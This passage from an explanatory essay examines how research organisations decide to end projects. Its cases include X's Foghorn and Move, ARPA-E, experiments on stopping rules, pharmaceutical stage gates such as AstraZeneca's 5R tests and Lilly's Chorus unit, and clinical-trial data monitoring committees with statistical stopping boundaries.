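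Teller writes that the team decided to "shelve" Foghorn, while Hannun writes that she decided to "kill" it. X had no stated plan to resume the project, so it was killed rather than shelved, but X's *The Foghorn Collection* makes the research and analysis available to anyone who wants to try again.

### Move, weeks before its launch

Move, a project to build robots and AI for the logistics industry, seems to have had no such number. Eugénie Rives, who led it, was weeks away from unveiling it to the public and installing it for a first customer when she and X's leaders decided, one afternoon around the start of 2019, to close it. She had one night before telling the team, and spent part of it writing herself a letter in which she called Move a good project with a good team, but "just not the right type of project for X".

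The technology had advanced well, but in Rives's account Move lacked the radical breakthrough that X looks for. She compares that standard to Google's search algorithm and the Haber-Bosch process for making fertilizer. She writes that the team had known it wasn't on track to meet the standard, but that optimism and loyalty to one another had kept them from facing this.

A standard like this can't work as Foghorn's did, because nobody can say in advance what measurable result would count as a radical breakthrough in logistics or when it should arrive. A team can therefore fall short for years without reaching a date on which it has clearly failed. Waiting for the first customer wouldn't have helped much either, since a satisfied customer would have shown that the robots were useful, which Rives doesn't seem to have doubted.

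The timing was probably sensible, although it looks wasteful. Once X had announced Move and a customer had begun to rely on it, stopping would have meant a public reversal and perhaps a broken promise, though Rives doesn't give this as a reason. Some of the technology went to Google, the robotics company Intrinsic and firms outside Alphabet, which suggests that Move was a capable project and that another company might reasonably have continued it.

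### Rewards, and how far to trust X's record

Rives called closing Move the most painful process of her career, but three years later she was helping to manage X's early-stage ideas, and members of her team had moved to Waymo and other Alphabet projects. Hannun went on to lead another moonshot. Teller told his Stanford audience that people need emotional and financial rewards for weeding out ideas, though he didn't say how large the payments are. In the 2025 interview, he described a team that had worked on a project for years and then gave an hours-long presentation on why X should end it. He said he was "super proud of them".

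X's expectation that most projects will end may matter more than its praise for stopping them. Teller said he aimed to kill more than half of the projects in the Foundry, so that people there would know the odds and could take pride in stopping for the right reasons. In the earlier example, where 20% of skilled managers' projects were bad, stopping one cut the estimated chance that the manager was skilled from 50% to 25%. Suppose instead that 50% of skilled managers' projects are bad, and 60% of unskilled managers' are. Stopping a project then cuts the estimate only to about 45%, so it does much less damage to the manager's reputation.

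Nearly everything known about how well this works comes from X. Fortune (2016) found Teller convincing on X's habit of looking for reasons to kill projects, but it was reporting a talk he gave. The figures also come from X. Teller says X evaluated about 2,000 potential moonshots in 15 years, and his estimate of a 1% chance of success seems to be a rule of thumb. He also concedes that the number of projects at X depends on how you count, since hundreds of ideas last a few hours, dozens last a few weeks and only handfuls last months. Most of the projects X kills may therefore be ideas that nobody had time to become attached to. A high kill rate is weak evidence of how readily X ends a two-year project with a full-time staff.

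Teller cites the high survival rate of projects that leave X as evidence that X kills the right ones. But a lab that killed too many projects would also have a high survival rate, because only the safest would get through. A better test would follow the projects that X stopped. Rives mentions one hopeful result of Foghorn. Former team members founded Ebb Carbon, a start-up, to remove carbon and reduce ocean acidity. Ebb Carbon uses a new approach, though, so its existence doesn't show that X was wrong about sea fuel.

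X may also close projects because of Alphabet's budget. Teller writes that a corporate lab has to place big bets without alarming the people who pay for it, and that X hopes to create significant growth for Alphabet without growing much itself. Under a fixed budget, X can drop a project to make room for a better one, and if Alphabet cut the budget, X might have to end projects whose prospects hadn't changed. Hannun and Rives told their stories on X's website, and neither mentions pressure from Alphabet to save money. An outsider can't tell from such accounts how many projects ended because they met a kill criterion and how many because money was short.

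### Public funders: DARPA and ARPA-E

Most public research agencies have little to do with a project once they have awarded the grant, but DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, stays involved. Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney recount that the Defense Department created it in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to help the United States avoid further technological surprises. Its program managers usually serve for three to five years. They typically divide a program into phases and set measurable targets for each, and a contractor that misses its targets may not get money for the next phase.

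Fixed terms can make managers more or less likely to stop a project. A new manager, like those in the study of Californian banks, may be quicker to admit that a predecessor's projects have failed. But a manager who will leave in a year can avoid an unpleasant decision by leaving a doubtful project to a successor. New managers may also end good projects to free money for their own.

ARPA-E, an agency of the US Energy Department, applies DARPA's methods to energy technology. Since 2009 it has given more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects, according to E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*. Its program directors serve renewable three-year terms. The National Academies explain that the law gives program directors the authority and the obligation to recommend that the agency's director end projects that fall short. The National Academies also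 found that program directors change the milestones, budgets and timelines of projects already under way.

In its early years, ARPA-E rarely used its power to end projects. Kramer (2014) reports that the agency had terminated 18 of the 362 projects it had funded, or 5%, although many others had changed their objectives. Some of the 362 were still running, so the final share may have been higher. This rate can't be compared directly with the Foundry's 50%, because ARPA-E rejects many ideas before funding them, while X counts ideas it has only begun to examine.

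*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) uses the agency's internal data to study what its staff do instead. Staff could abandon a project, or shrink or extend its budget or timeline. They made changes often, especially to timelines, and responded more strongly to poor performance than to good. This roughly suits an agency that makes risky bets, because it can accept more doubtful projects if it ends or cuts back the ones that go badly.

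Goldstein and Kearney also compared projects that staff had cut with others that ended up about the same size. The cut projects were less likely to produce research results in the short term. Staff may have correctly picked out the weaker projects, or the cuts themselves may have reduced the output, because a team that loses a year of funding may lose people and leave experiments unfinished. The comparison can't fully separate these explanations or show whether the cut projects would have succeeded later. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management, combined with a high tolerance for risk at the start, can make this kind of public research funding more productive.

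Evidence from an older American program suggests that public funders seldom stop work for technical reasons. The Advanced Technology Program shared the cost of companies' research, and by its own count, 77 of the 768 awards it made between 1990 and September 2004 ended early. Of these, 56% ended for business reasons, such as a change of strategy or ownership. Only 14% ended for lack of technical progress, about 11 projects, or 1.4% of all awards. Either the program chose its projects very well or it let many disappointing ones run to the end of their funding.

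### Do preset rules make managers stop?

Labs and funders can't easily test their own stopping rules, because they don't run the same project with and without one. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) tested stopping rules in experiments where senior executives had to decide whether to continue a failing product.

A follow-up study, *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006), used a similar case. A company can spend $2.5 million on machinery to launch an improved valve for truck emissions. Two years after the launch, the valve's market share is well below the forecast because of a production problem that nobody can correct. An analyst's new forecast shows that continuing is worth far less than the cash from selling the equipment. Participants therefore had all the information they needed to apply the forward-looking rule,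 under which the company should stop.

In the 1997 study, all 20 academic experts who saw the financial information chose to stop. Among the executives, between 45% and 100% continued, depending on the condition. Giving them better information didn't help much, and neither did asking them to write their own stopping rule at launch. Having them commit at launch to a rule already set for them worked better, and bringing in a new person to decide whether to stop worked slightly better still. No remedy fully matched the control condition used as a benchmark, in which 27 of 41 executives stopped.

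This is awkward for X, whose teams agree on their own kill criteria when a project starts. People who write their own criteria may set them too low or feel free to revise them later. Foghorn's team was partly protected because it based its limit on the price of gasoline and included an experienced cost engineer. A team choosing a milestone for a robot's reliability, for example, would have no market price to guide it and might do better to let someone else set the number.

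Putting someone new in charge of the decision also has limits. Biyalogorsky and colleagues put some participants in charge of a product launch and told them that its success would help their careers, while others only gave anonymous opinions to a boss who decided. Two-thirds of the participants were MBA students and the rest were midlevel managers. Of the 130 in the final analysis, 52% continued the losing product. After accounting for participants' beliefs about the product's prospects, the researchers found no clear effect of having been in charge. People who had started out optimistic didn't adjust enough to the bad news, whether or not they had made the launch decision. A new manager who has read and believed the original forecast may therefore be almost as reluctant to stop as the old one.

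A stopping rule can make people more likely to continue a project that only just misses it. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) gave the valve case to 128 MBA students and told some of them that the product needed a market share of at least 25%. It had reached 23.75%. Among students who had taken no part in the launch, 68.8% of those with the rule continued, compared with 35.5% of those without it. When Liang repeated the experiment with a minimum of 10% and a result of 9.5%, 56% of the newcomers with the rule continued, compared with 25% of those without it. For students who had launched the product themselves, the rule made no significant difference in either experiment.

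Liang argues that the minimum became a target, and that people try harder when a target is close. Newcomers may also have taken the minimum as a sign of what the company considered acceptable, and so seen 23.75% as a decent result. Either way, a rule is weakest when a project narrowly misses it, which is when managers most need one. However, the students were free to ignore the rule, so the experiment shows what happens when a kill criterion is only advice, whereas a company that ended every project below 25% would have stopped this one.

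How managers think about a project at the start may matter as much as who decides later. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) presented the first decision as a real option, a small commitment that lets the company continue or stop when it learns more. People who saw the project this way took later bad news more seriously and were less likely to persist. In that setting, keeping the original decision-maker worked better than bringing in a new one, the reverse of the 1997 result. Someone who approved a project after agreeing that a particular result would decide its future may be well placed to act on that result.

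Funding a project in phases goes further, because it changes what happens if nobody makes a decision. A project with money for only one phase ends unless someone approves more, so the manager has to make a case for continuing.

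## Stage gates in drug development

Drug companies also fund projects in phases. A committee must approve each new phase at a stage gate, a scheduled review of the kind Cooper described. Drug development offers good evidence on how stage gates work because most companies use the same few phases and several databases count how many drugs get through each one.

### From candidate to approval

A company first nominates a candidate, the molecule it hopes to turn into a medicine, and tests it in cells and animals. Phase I trials then check safety and dose, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II trials look for signs that the drug works in patients, and phase III trials test it in many more patients. If the phase III trials succeed, the company asks a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell the drug. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical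 companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) puts the time from the first human dose to approval at eight to ten years.

At each gate, the committee typically sees the results so far, a plan and budget for the next trial, and a sales forecast. It can compare the results with the target product profile, in which the company sets out how safe and effective the drug must be and what it must offer the market. A profile written before the trial can serve as a kill criterion, as long as the committee doesn't relax it when a drug falls slightly short.

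The committee also sees an estimate of the drug's chance of approval, which is the p in the forward-looking rule. Companies use these estimates to adjust a project's expected costs and returns for risk, according to *Enhancing the Efficiency of Pharmaceutical R&D*, a paper by Roland, Fox and Baker from the data and consulting company IQVIA. The paper also notes that large companies often concentrate this analysis on drugs close to the market and give early projects much less support, so committees at the early gates have less analysis to inform their decisions.

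Besides Cooper's choices of go, kill, hold or recycle, the committee can try the drug in a different disease or license it to another company. A separate monitoring committee watches patients' results during a trial.

### How the phases multiply

A drug's chance of getting from phase I to approval is the product of its chances at each step. The table uses rates for 2014 to 2023 from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), a paper for the data company Citeline. The paper covers 10,954 programs, each for one drug being developed for one disease.

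| Step | Share that succeed | Left from 1,000 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% | 473 |
| Phase II | 28.0% | 132 |
| Phase III | 55.0% | 73 |
| Regulator's review | 91.8% | 67 |

The overall rate is therefore

0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 = 0.067, or 6.7%

Attrition is the share of programs entering a phase that never reach the next one, for any reason. It is highest in phase II, at 72%, although more programs end in phase I because more enter it. A typical program's chance of approval rises from about 7% at the start of phase I to 14% at the start of phase II and 50% at the start of phase III.

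Schuhmacher and colleagues find an average success rate of 14.3% for 18 large companies between 2006 and 2022, more than twice Citeline's figure. Much of the gap probably comes from what they count. If a drug fails in three diseases and is approved for a fourth, Citeline counts one success in four, while Schuhmacher and colleagues count one success in one. Large companies also get about two-thirds of their newly approved drugs from outside, mainly from biotech firms, and may buy some after early trials have gone well, which would raise their success rate. The 14.3% is an average that weights every company equally. Pooling their drugs gives 274 approvals out of 2,092, or 13.1%.

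Citeline's rate has been falling. It was 10.4% in an earlier analysis of the same database, covering 2003 to 2011. Most of the decline comes from phase I, where the success rate fell from 64% to 47.3%. That drop alone would have lowered the overall rate to about 7.7%. Chancellor attributes this partly to stricter gates. Companies increasingly enroll patients in phase I and look for early signs that the drug works, so they can drop weak drugs before paying for larger trials.

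The drugs that survived phase I did slightly worse in later trials, with phase II success falling from 32% to 28% and phase III success from 60% to 55%. If companies had only been catching the same failures sooner, these rates should have risen. Chancellor suggests that they fell because companies have already developed the easier drugs and because cancer drugs, which have a success rate of only 4.7%, make up a growing share of the total. The decline may since have stopped. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that industry-wide success rates in 2025 were unchanged from the year before.

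### When a higher success rate costs more

A company can raise its success rate and still waste more money. Roland and colleagues show this with a hypothetical company that improves its overall clinical success rate from 11% to 12% in two different ways.

| | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III | Overall | Cost per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 45% | 38% | 65% | 11% | $2.8 billion |
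| Stricter in phase I | 34% | 50% | 70% | 12% | $2.5 billion |
| More lenient in phases I and II | 60% | 40% | 50% | 12% | $2.9 billion |

Two companies each start with 1,000 drugs, one with strict stage gates and the other with lenient ones. The strict company takes 340 drugs into phase II and 170 into phase III, and 119 succeed. The lenient company takes 600 into phase II and 240 into phase III, and 120 succeed. Because late trials cost much more than early ones, the lenient company spends about $400 million more per approved drug.

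A high success rate in phase I can therefore mean that the drugs are good or that the gate is lenient. Roland reports that among smaller companies, programs that used AI succeeded in phase I 75% of the time over the most recent three years, much more often than similar programs without it. He argues that a lenient gate alone doesn't explain the difference, because the two groups had about the same success rate in phase II. The test is reasonable, but the group was small, and too few of its drugs had finished phase III for a comparison at that stage.

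### Failed trials and chosen stops

Attrition figures combine drugs that didn't work with drugs that companies dropped for business reasons. Suppose a drug has done well in phase II and has a 50% chance of approval. Phase III will cost $300 million, and an approved drug would be worth $1 billion, so continuing would gain the company an average of $200 million. If a rival launches a similar drug and halves the value of this one, continuing would lose an average of $50 million, so the company should stop even though the drug works as well as it did before.

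*Phase II failures* (Arrowsmith, 2011), the best-known count of such decisions, covers 108 drugs or major new uses of drugs that failed in phase II between 2008 and 2010. Companies gave reasons for 87 of them. Insufficient efficacy accounted for 51%, strategic reasons for 29% and safety for 19%. Of the 25 strategic stops, 16 involved drugs aimed at validated targets, parts of the body's chemistry already known to be worth acting on. Arrowsmith infers that some of these drugs were too similar to others that were further ahead. Strategic reasons could account for 23% to 43% of all 108 failures, depending on how many of the 21 unexplained ones were strategic.

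Drugs in the last stage of testing provide stronger evidence because they have already passed the earlier gates. *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2016) followed 640 new drugs that entered pivotal trials, the ones meant to support approval, between 1998 and 2008. Of these, 344 failed, 57% of them for lack of efficacy, 17% for safety and 22% for commercial reasons. Companies dropped 74 drugs for commercial reasons, about one in nine of the 640. They published trial results in peer-reviewed journals for only 6 of the 74, so it is very hard for outsiders to tell how many were good drugs.

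Later figures vary widely. Arrowsmith and Miller (2013), in *Phase II and Phase III attrition rates 2011-2012*, attribute 56% of explained failures to lack of efficacy and 28% to safety problems, leaving at most 16% for everything else. They included phase III failures and counted a drug as a safety failure if its effective dose was too close to its harmful one. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, reviewed 36 datasets from 1963 to 2016 and found that an average of 23.5% of failures had non-biological causes. This category includes undisclosed reasons as well as business ones.

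AdisInsight's *Discontinued and Suspended clinical trials in 2024* lists 226 trials stopped or suspended for strategic reasons between January and July, and 65 for failing to show efficacy or safety. By contrast, Clinical Trials Arena found that business or strategic decisions accounted for 3.6% of terminated trials from 2010 to 2021. Both sources count trials rather than drugs. Who funded the trials may explain part of the difference between their figures. In *The global landscape of pediatric monoclonal antibody (mAb) clinical trials*, companies ended 19 trials for strategic reasons, 20 for scientific reasons and 18 for operational reasons. Governments, universities and other funders mostly ended trials because of practical problems, such as finding too few patients. A count that includes many trials from these other funders will show a lower share stopped for strategic reasons.

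Some strategic stops have scientific causes. According to Applied Clinical Trials, companies often end a cancer trial because the drug did badly in another trial or did better in a different disease. Genetic evidence from Razuvayevskaya and colleagues also suggests that some companies citing business reasons had lost confidence in the drug. But some drugs counted as efficacy failures were probably capable, because a drug can work without beating its rivals. Agouron Pharmaceuticals shelved Thymitaq, a cancer drug that was "clearly active", because it wasn't superior enough to justify the investment, and the review *Drug repurposing* discusses it under efficacy.

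Roughly a tenth to a quarter of late-stage drug failures are probably capable drugs that companies dropped for commercial reasons. This estimate assumes that most drugs dropped for those reasons during pivotal trials had a fair chance of working, which is likely given that about half of all phase III programs win approval. Some of those drugs might later have proved valuable to someone else.

### Why failing drugs are hard to stop

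Companies also keep developing many drugs that they should have dropped. In 2004 a Novartis executive, Gary Cupit, told an audience that "we always cling to products a year longer than we should". Pharmaceutical Executive's *Knowing When to Pull the Plug On Your Experimental Drug* (2004) put the cost of a drug in clinical trials at about $30,000 a day, so the extra year would cost about $11 million.

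Peck, Lendrem and colleagues (2015), in *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?*, ask what prevents companies from using "quick-kill" strategies, which try to end weak projects earlier so that fewer fail in expensive late trials. The Medicine Maker, introducing an interview with Dennis Lendrem, notes that companies sometimes apply to begin human trials despite unpromising data. McMeekin, Lendrem and colleagues (2020), in *Schrödinger's Pipeline and the Outsourcing of Pharmaceutical Innovation*, call the reluctance to end failing projects quickly "progression bias" and argue that it does the most harm by delaying good drugs.

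Suppose a company can develop only one drug at a time, and each has a 10% chance of success. A successful drug takes eight years, and the company takes four years to give up on a failure. On average, it will work through nine failures before its first success, which takes

9 × 4 + 8 = 44 years

Halving the time it takes to give up on a failed drug would save 18 years, compared with only four years from halving the time it takes to develop a successful one.

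Trying to speed up successful drugs can even delay the first success. If the company starts preparing for phase III before the phase II results are in, a successful drug may take only four years, but each failure might take an extra six months. The first success would then take an average of 44.5 years, slightly longer than before. McMeekin and colleagues call this the development speed paradox, and note that productivity fell in the 1990s even as companies halved their development times.

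Faster decisions will also stop more drugs that would have been worth finishing. Suppose that giving up after two years means dropping a fifth of the good drugs, so that each candidate's chance of success falls from 10% to 8%. The first success still comes sooner, after an average of 31 years instead of 44. A company with many other candidates may reasonably accept this trade, but patients who needed one of the dropped drugs would not be better off if nobody else developed it.

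The way companies reward staff helps explain why they don't stop projects sooner. Roland and colleagues write that one department usually handles research and early trials, then passes the drug to another for late trials. Companies commonly set the first department targets for the number of projects it moves forward and reward its staff for meeting them. A scientist can therefore meet this year's target with a weak drug that fails several years later in the other department. If many weak drugs get through, the late pipeline eventually runs short, and managers may relax the early gates again to refill it. Early success rates then look better for a while, but phase III results later get worse.

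The consultancy BCG describes this as rewarding progress-seeking at the expense of truth-seeking. A progress-seeking team asks what it must show to pass the next gate, while a truth-seeking team asks whether the drug will work and designs experiments that could show it won't.

Large companies hoped to avoid progression bias by leaving more early research to small firms. McMeekin and colleagues doubt that this helps, because firms with only one or two drugs are even more reluctant to stop development, as Guedj and Scharfstein also concluded. The owners of a small firm may also hope to sell it before anyone knows whether its drug works, which would give them a reason to play down the risks.

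### AstraZeneca's five tests

AstraZeneca tried to correct these incentives with a stricter set of questions. Its research productivity was below the industry average from 2005 to 2010, and it began overhauling its research in 2011. The company's own review, *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014), covered its small-molecule projects from those years (conventional chemical drugs, such as most pills). According to the summary in BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018), AstraZeneca had been bringing more drugs than average into late development, but a higher share of them failed there. One would expect this pattern from a company that rewarded progress.

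AstraZeneca's drug projects failed mainly because of safety problems, weak evidence for the target, a lack of proof that the drug was acting on it, and poor patient selection. The company turned these lessons into five tests, known as the 5R framework.

| Test | What the team has to show |
|---|---|
| Right target | Acting on this target is likely to affect the disease |
| Right tissue | Enough of the drug reaches the right part of the body and acts on the target there |
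| Right safety | The effective dose is far enough below the harmful one |
| Right patient | The company can identify the people most likely to benefit |
| Right commercial potential | The drug will be different enough from its rivals to be worth paying for |

The first four tests help a committee understand a failure as well as prevent one. If a drug doesn't help patients in phase II and the company never checked that the drug reached the diseased tissue, the company can't tell whether the target was wrong or the molecule was poor. The team can then ask for money to try a similar molecule, and the committee has no good basis for refusing. If the drug reached the tissue and acted on the target but patients didn't improve, the case for trying another molecule is much weaker.

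The fifth test allows the committee to drop a capable drug openly. A drug that passes the other four can still fail this one if a rival will do the same job. Checking for rivals early should prevent some of the strategic stops that Arrowsmith found in phase II, though a rival can still appear later.

*Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* adds a sixth factor, the right culture, because the tests work only if teams answer them honestly. AstraZeneca encouraged what it called truth-seeking, along with more rigorous and quantitative decisions. It also stopped aiming for a large number of projects. Mene Pangalos, who led much of its research, said the company "cut back the pipeline significantly" to concentrate on quality.

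The Pharma Letter's *AstraZeneca boasts of quadrupling of R&D productivity at biotech unit* (2018) reports that, at one of AstraZeneca's research units, the share of candidates that went from nomination to the end of phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. The figures come from an analysis by AstraZeneca's own staff.

The second period is too short to show what happened to drugs chosen under the new system. Clinical development alone takes eight to ten years, so few candidates nominated in 2012 could have finished phase III by 2016, and many of the drugs that finished it in those years must have started before 2011. The 19% therefore mostly combines early results from newer drugs with late results from older ones, which may have benefited from the 5R tests only partway through development.

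AstraZeneca could also have raised its success rate from 4% to 19% just by dropping its weakest projects, without producing more medicines. At 4%, a company needs 100 candidates for every four that finish phase III, but at 19% it needs only about 21. Avoiding dozens of failures would still save the company money.

BioCentury objects that the figures cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and considers novel biology a better test of the framework. A company can raise its technical success rate by choosing targets that others have already validated, but such drugs are more likely to resemble a competitor's, so they may do worse on the fifth test. An easier mix of diseases is probably not the main reason for AstraZeneca's success rate, since cancer is one of its largest fields and cancer drugs have one of the lowest success rates in Citeline's data.

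Some improvement was also likely whatever AstraZeneca did, because companies usually reform after an unusually bad period, and such periods tend to be followed by better ones. But Filipova and colleagues found that 78.3% of the 102 AstraZeneca drugs from 2012 to 2016 failed, compared with 87% to 95% of drugs that entered trials in all other datasets from the 2000s and 2010s. This comparison still relies on AstraZeneca's own numbers.

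In a later, outside analysis, Schuhmacher and colleagues found that AstraZeneca won 17 approvals from 129 drugs between 2006 and 2022. That is 13.2%, almost the same as the 13.1% for all 18 companies combined. This doesn't refute the company's claim, because the figure includes five years before the overhaul and many drugs that entered trials too late to win approval by 2022. Following every drug that entered trials after 2011 until it was approved or dropped would be a much better test, and most of those that entered soon after 2011 have now had enough time to reach one of those outcomes.

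Chancellor credits frameworks like 5R with raising the probability of success and thinks they helped produce AstraZeneca's recent run of approvals. AstraZeneca probably got better at choosing drugs, because the rise from 4% to 19% was large and went against the industry's trend. It is much less clear how much of the improvement came from the five tests and how much from the smaller pipeline or better science.

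### Chorus, a separate unit for early testing

Eli Lilly took early testing away from the teams that wanted a drug to advance. *A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D* (Owens, Raddad and colleagues, 2015) describes Chorus as a small, independent unit within Lilly that takes a drug from candidate selection to proof of concept, the first good evidence in people that the drug does what it should. Its staff then hand over the results, so they have work to do whether or not the drug succeeds.

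Longman, writing in the trade publication *In Vivo*, explains that Chorus does only the work needed to answer its proof-of-concept question and skips much of the preparation for pivotal trials. Pink Sheet's *Lilly Sings A New Tune* describes its method as small, targeted experiments. A normal team prepares for late trials while the early ones are still running, so that a successful drug loses no time. Skipping that preparation saves Lilly money if the drug fails, but if it succeeds, someone has to do the work later, and the drug reaches patients more slowly.

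Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many drugs fail. In the earlier example, the first success took an average of 44 years. Suppose that skipping the preparation saves six months on each failure and adds a year to each success. The average falls to 40.5 years, because the company saves six months nine times and loses a year once. If half of all drugs succeeded, the same change would increase the average from 12 years to 12.5. Chorus's approach therefore makes much more sense for early drugs with poor odds than for a drug that is already likely to work.

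Before Chorus had proved itself, Longman reported plenty of skepticism within Lilly's main research group, and perhaps some anxiety. That is understandable, since a cheap unit that drops drugs quickly makes slower teams look wasteful. A fair comparison would also be difficult, because if the main teams kept their favorite drugs and sent Chorus the doubtful ones, Chorus would have more failures however good its methods were. Owens and colleagues report on Chorus's first decade, but their paper is the unit's own account.

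Separating Chorus's testers from the drug's supporters removes one source of bias, but Lilly's managers still have to act on the results. Chorus can't prevent them from paying for another trial after a disappointing result, which they may want to do if they have told investors about the drug or have little else to develop.

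## Giving an outside committee the power to call a stop

Chorus separated a drug's testers from its supporters, but both groups worked for Lilly. Large clinical trials often go further and show the early results only to outsiders. The sponsor, usually the drug company paying for the trial, appoints a data monitoring committee to review the results while the trial is running and advise whether it should continue. Some trials call it a data and safety monitoring board.

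The committee has a narrower job than the managers at a stage gate. It judges how the trial is affecting patients and whether the trial can still answer its question, and it leaves sales forecasts to the company. Unlike the teams at X, who apply kill criteria to their own work, its members have no project of their own to defend. Advisers to the US National Institutes of Health proposed such committees in 1967 because they doubted that people closely involved in a trial could judge its early results objectively.

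### Members, data and powers

Under FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), a committee can have as few as three members. Most are doctors who specialize in the disease, with at least one statistician and sometimes an ethicist. The sponsor usually chooses and pays the members. The FDA recommends that they have no other ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor, and that sponsors exclude the trial's investigators and anyone known for strong views about the treatment. The FDA requires a committee only for some emergency research done without patients' consent. However, FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft update, strongly recommends one whenever participants are at risk of death or serious illness.

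In a blinded trial, patients and their doctors don't know who is taking the drug. A statistician, preferably one with no part in running the trial, prepares a two-part report for the committee. The sponsor can read the open part, which covers matters like recruitment and dropouts. Normally only the committee and the statistician see the closed part, which compares the results of the treatment groups. In *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)*, a trial of stopping antibiotics, the committee tells the people running the trial only whether to continue or stop.

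This secrecy keeps the sponsor from adjusting the trial to suit the results. Suppose a company is testing a drug for heart failure and wants to switch to measuring survival because a similar drug has just been shown to save lives. If its executives have already seen who is dying, nobody can tell whether that was their real reason. The FDA warns that someone who knows the results could give them away even by a facial expression.

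The committee usually recommends continuing. It can also recommend stopping the trial, changing the dose or the kind of patient enrolled, or suspending enrollment until someone resolves a particular uncertainty. *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* covers 586 trials that reported analyzing their results partway through. Of these, 53 stopped early because the treatment was clearly beneficial, 22 because of harm, 28 because the trial was unlikely to succeed, and 26 for other reasons. The other 457 ran to their planned end or beyond.

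Halted trials are more likely to have stopped because of their data if they had a monitoring committee. *Data monitoring committees in pediatric randomized controlled trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that scientific data from the trial were the stated reason for stopping in 15.7% of halted children's trials with a committee, compared with 7.3% of those without one. The committees may not have caused all of this difference, because sponsors tend to appoint them for larger trials.

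### Why sponsors follow the advice

The sponsor makes the final decision, and the FDA will "rarely, if ever, tell a sponsor which decision to make". Even so, sponsors appear to refuse a committee's recommendation only rarely, although there are no good counts of refusals.

An outside committee's recommendation to stop a trial is hard to dispute, partly because the sponsor hasn't seen the results. To argue with the committee, the sponsor would have to ask for the data, and once it has them, it can no longer change the trial without raising suspicion. It can therefore accept the recommendation or risk spoiling a trial that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

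A sponsor also can't easily overrule a warning about harm in secret. It must investigate the warning, and if it finds a reasonable possibility that the drug caused serious unexpected harm, it must tell the FDA and the doctors running the trial. The ethics boards that oversee research at each hospital can act on the committee's recommendation themselves. After the trial, the FDA can ask for the committee's records and the data it used. Some trials add a further duty, as in *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, a cancer trial whose steering committee makes the final decision but must notify the ethics committee if it doesn't follow the advice.

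Professional opinion adds to the pressure on companies to heed a monitoring board. *Don't Mess with the DSMB*, an editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (Drazen and Wood, 2010), calls interference with a board "very bad, even self-destructive, behavior". If a company continued a trial after a warning and more patients died, it would probably also face lawsuits in which the warning was the main evidence.

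### Stopping boundaries

A committee that looks at the results often enough will eventually see something alarming or exciting by chance. Statisticians measure how surprising a difference is with a z-score, which divides the difference by the amount it would typically vary by luck. In a trial with two equal groups, if a patients have died in one group and b in the other, then approximately

z = (a − b) ÷ √(a + b)

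If the treatment has no effect, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time. Researchers who analyze a trial's results once, at the end, usually treat a score outside this range as showing a real difference.

If the committee looks at the data five times, at equal intervals, and stops as soon as z passes 1.96 in either direction, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. This is lower than the chance of at least one false alarm in five separate trials, which is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, because each look includes all the patients from the one before.

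Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a widely used correction in 1979. With K planned looks, the critical value at look k is

zₖ = C × √(K ÷ k)

C is a constant chosen to keep the total chance of a false alarm across all the looks at 5%. For five looks, C is 2.04. The table applies the rule to a trial that will end after 500 deaths, with a look after every 100.

| Look | Deaths so far | Critical z | Chance of a z this large at that look if the drug does nothing | Smallest split that crosses the boundary |
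|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.56 | 0.0005% | 73 to 27 |
| 2 | 200 | 3.23 | 0.13% | 123 to 77 |
| 3 | 300 | 2.63 | 0.84% | 173 to 127 |
| 4 | 400 | 2.28 | 2.3% | 223 to 177 |
| 5 | 500 | 2.04 | 4.1% | 273 to 227 |

In this trial, the boundary is a gap of 46 deaths at every look. A gap that wide would be extraordinary early on, when few people have died, but only moderately surprising by the end. Under the uncorrected rule, a split of 60 to 40 at the first look would have been enough to stop the trial.

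The early looks raise the threshold for the final analysis only slightly, to a z-score of 2.04. A final split of 272 to 228 has a z-score of 1.97, which would count as a real difference in a trial with a single analysis but narrowly misses the threshold here.

Other rules divide the 5% differently. The Haybittle–Peto rule, described in teaching slides from the University of Washington (2023), requires a z-score of 3 at every early look and 1.96 at the end, which raises the total chance of a false alarm only slightly above 5%. O'Brien and Fleming's original method requires the number and timing of the looks to be fixed in advance. Lan and DeMets (1983) removed this restriction. Their method instead fixes in advance how much of the 5% may be used up by each point in the trial, so a committee can meet sooner if it is worried.

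These boundaries are guidelines, and a committee can recommend continuing after a drug has crossed one, for example because a new safety problem has made the benefit less certain. Ellenberg (2012) argues in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* that members should otherwise apply the rule they agreed to, and that if they would not believe a result that crossed the boundary, they should have asked for a stricter boundary at the start. Statisticians still disagree about how strict to be. Critics of early stopping point out that trials that stop early for benefit tend to overstate that benefit. Defenders reply that the exaggeration is small and correctable, and that giving patients the worse treatment just to improve an estimate is hard to justify.

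### Harm and futility

Committees usually require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, because continuing with a harmful drug injures the volunteers, while wrongly dropping a safe one may deprive future patients of it. The threshold still can't be too low, because a committee that compares dozens of side effects will find some differences by chance.

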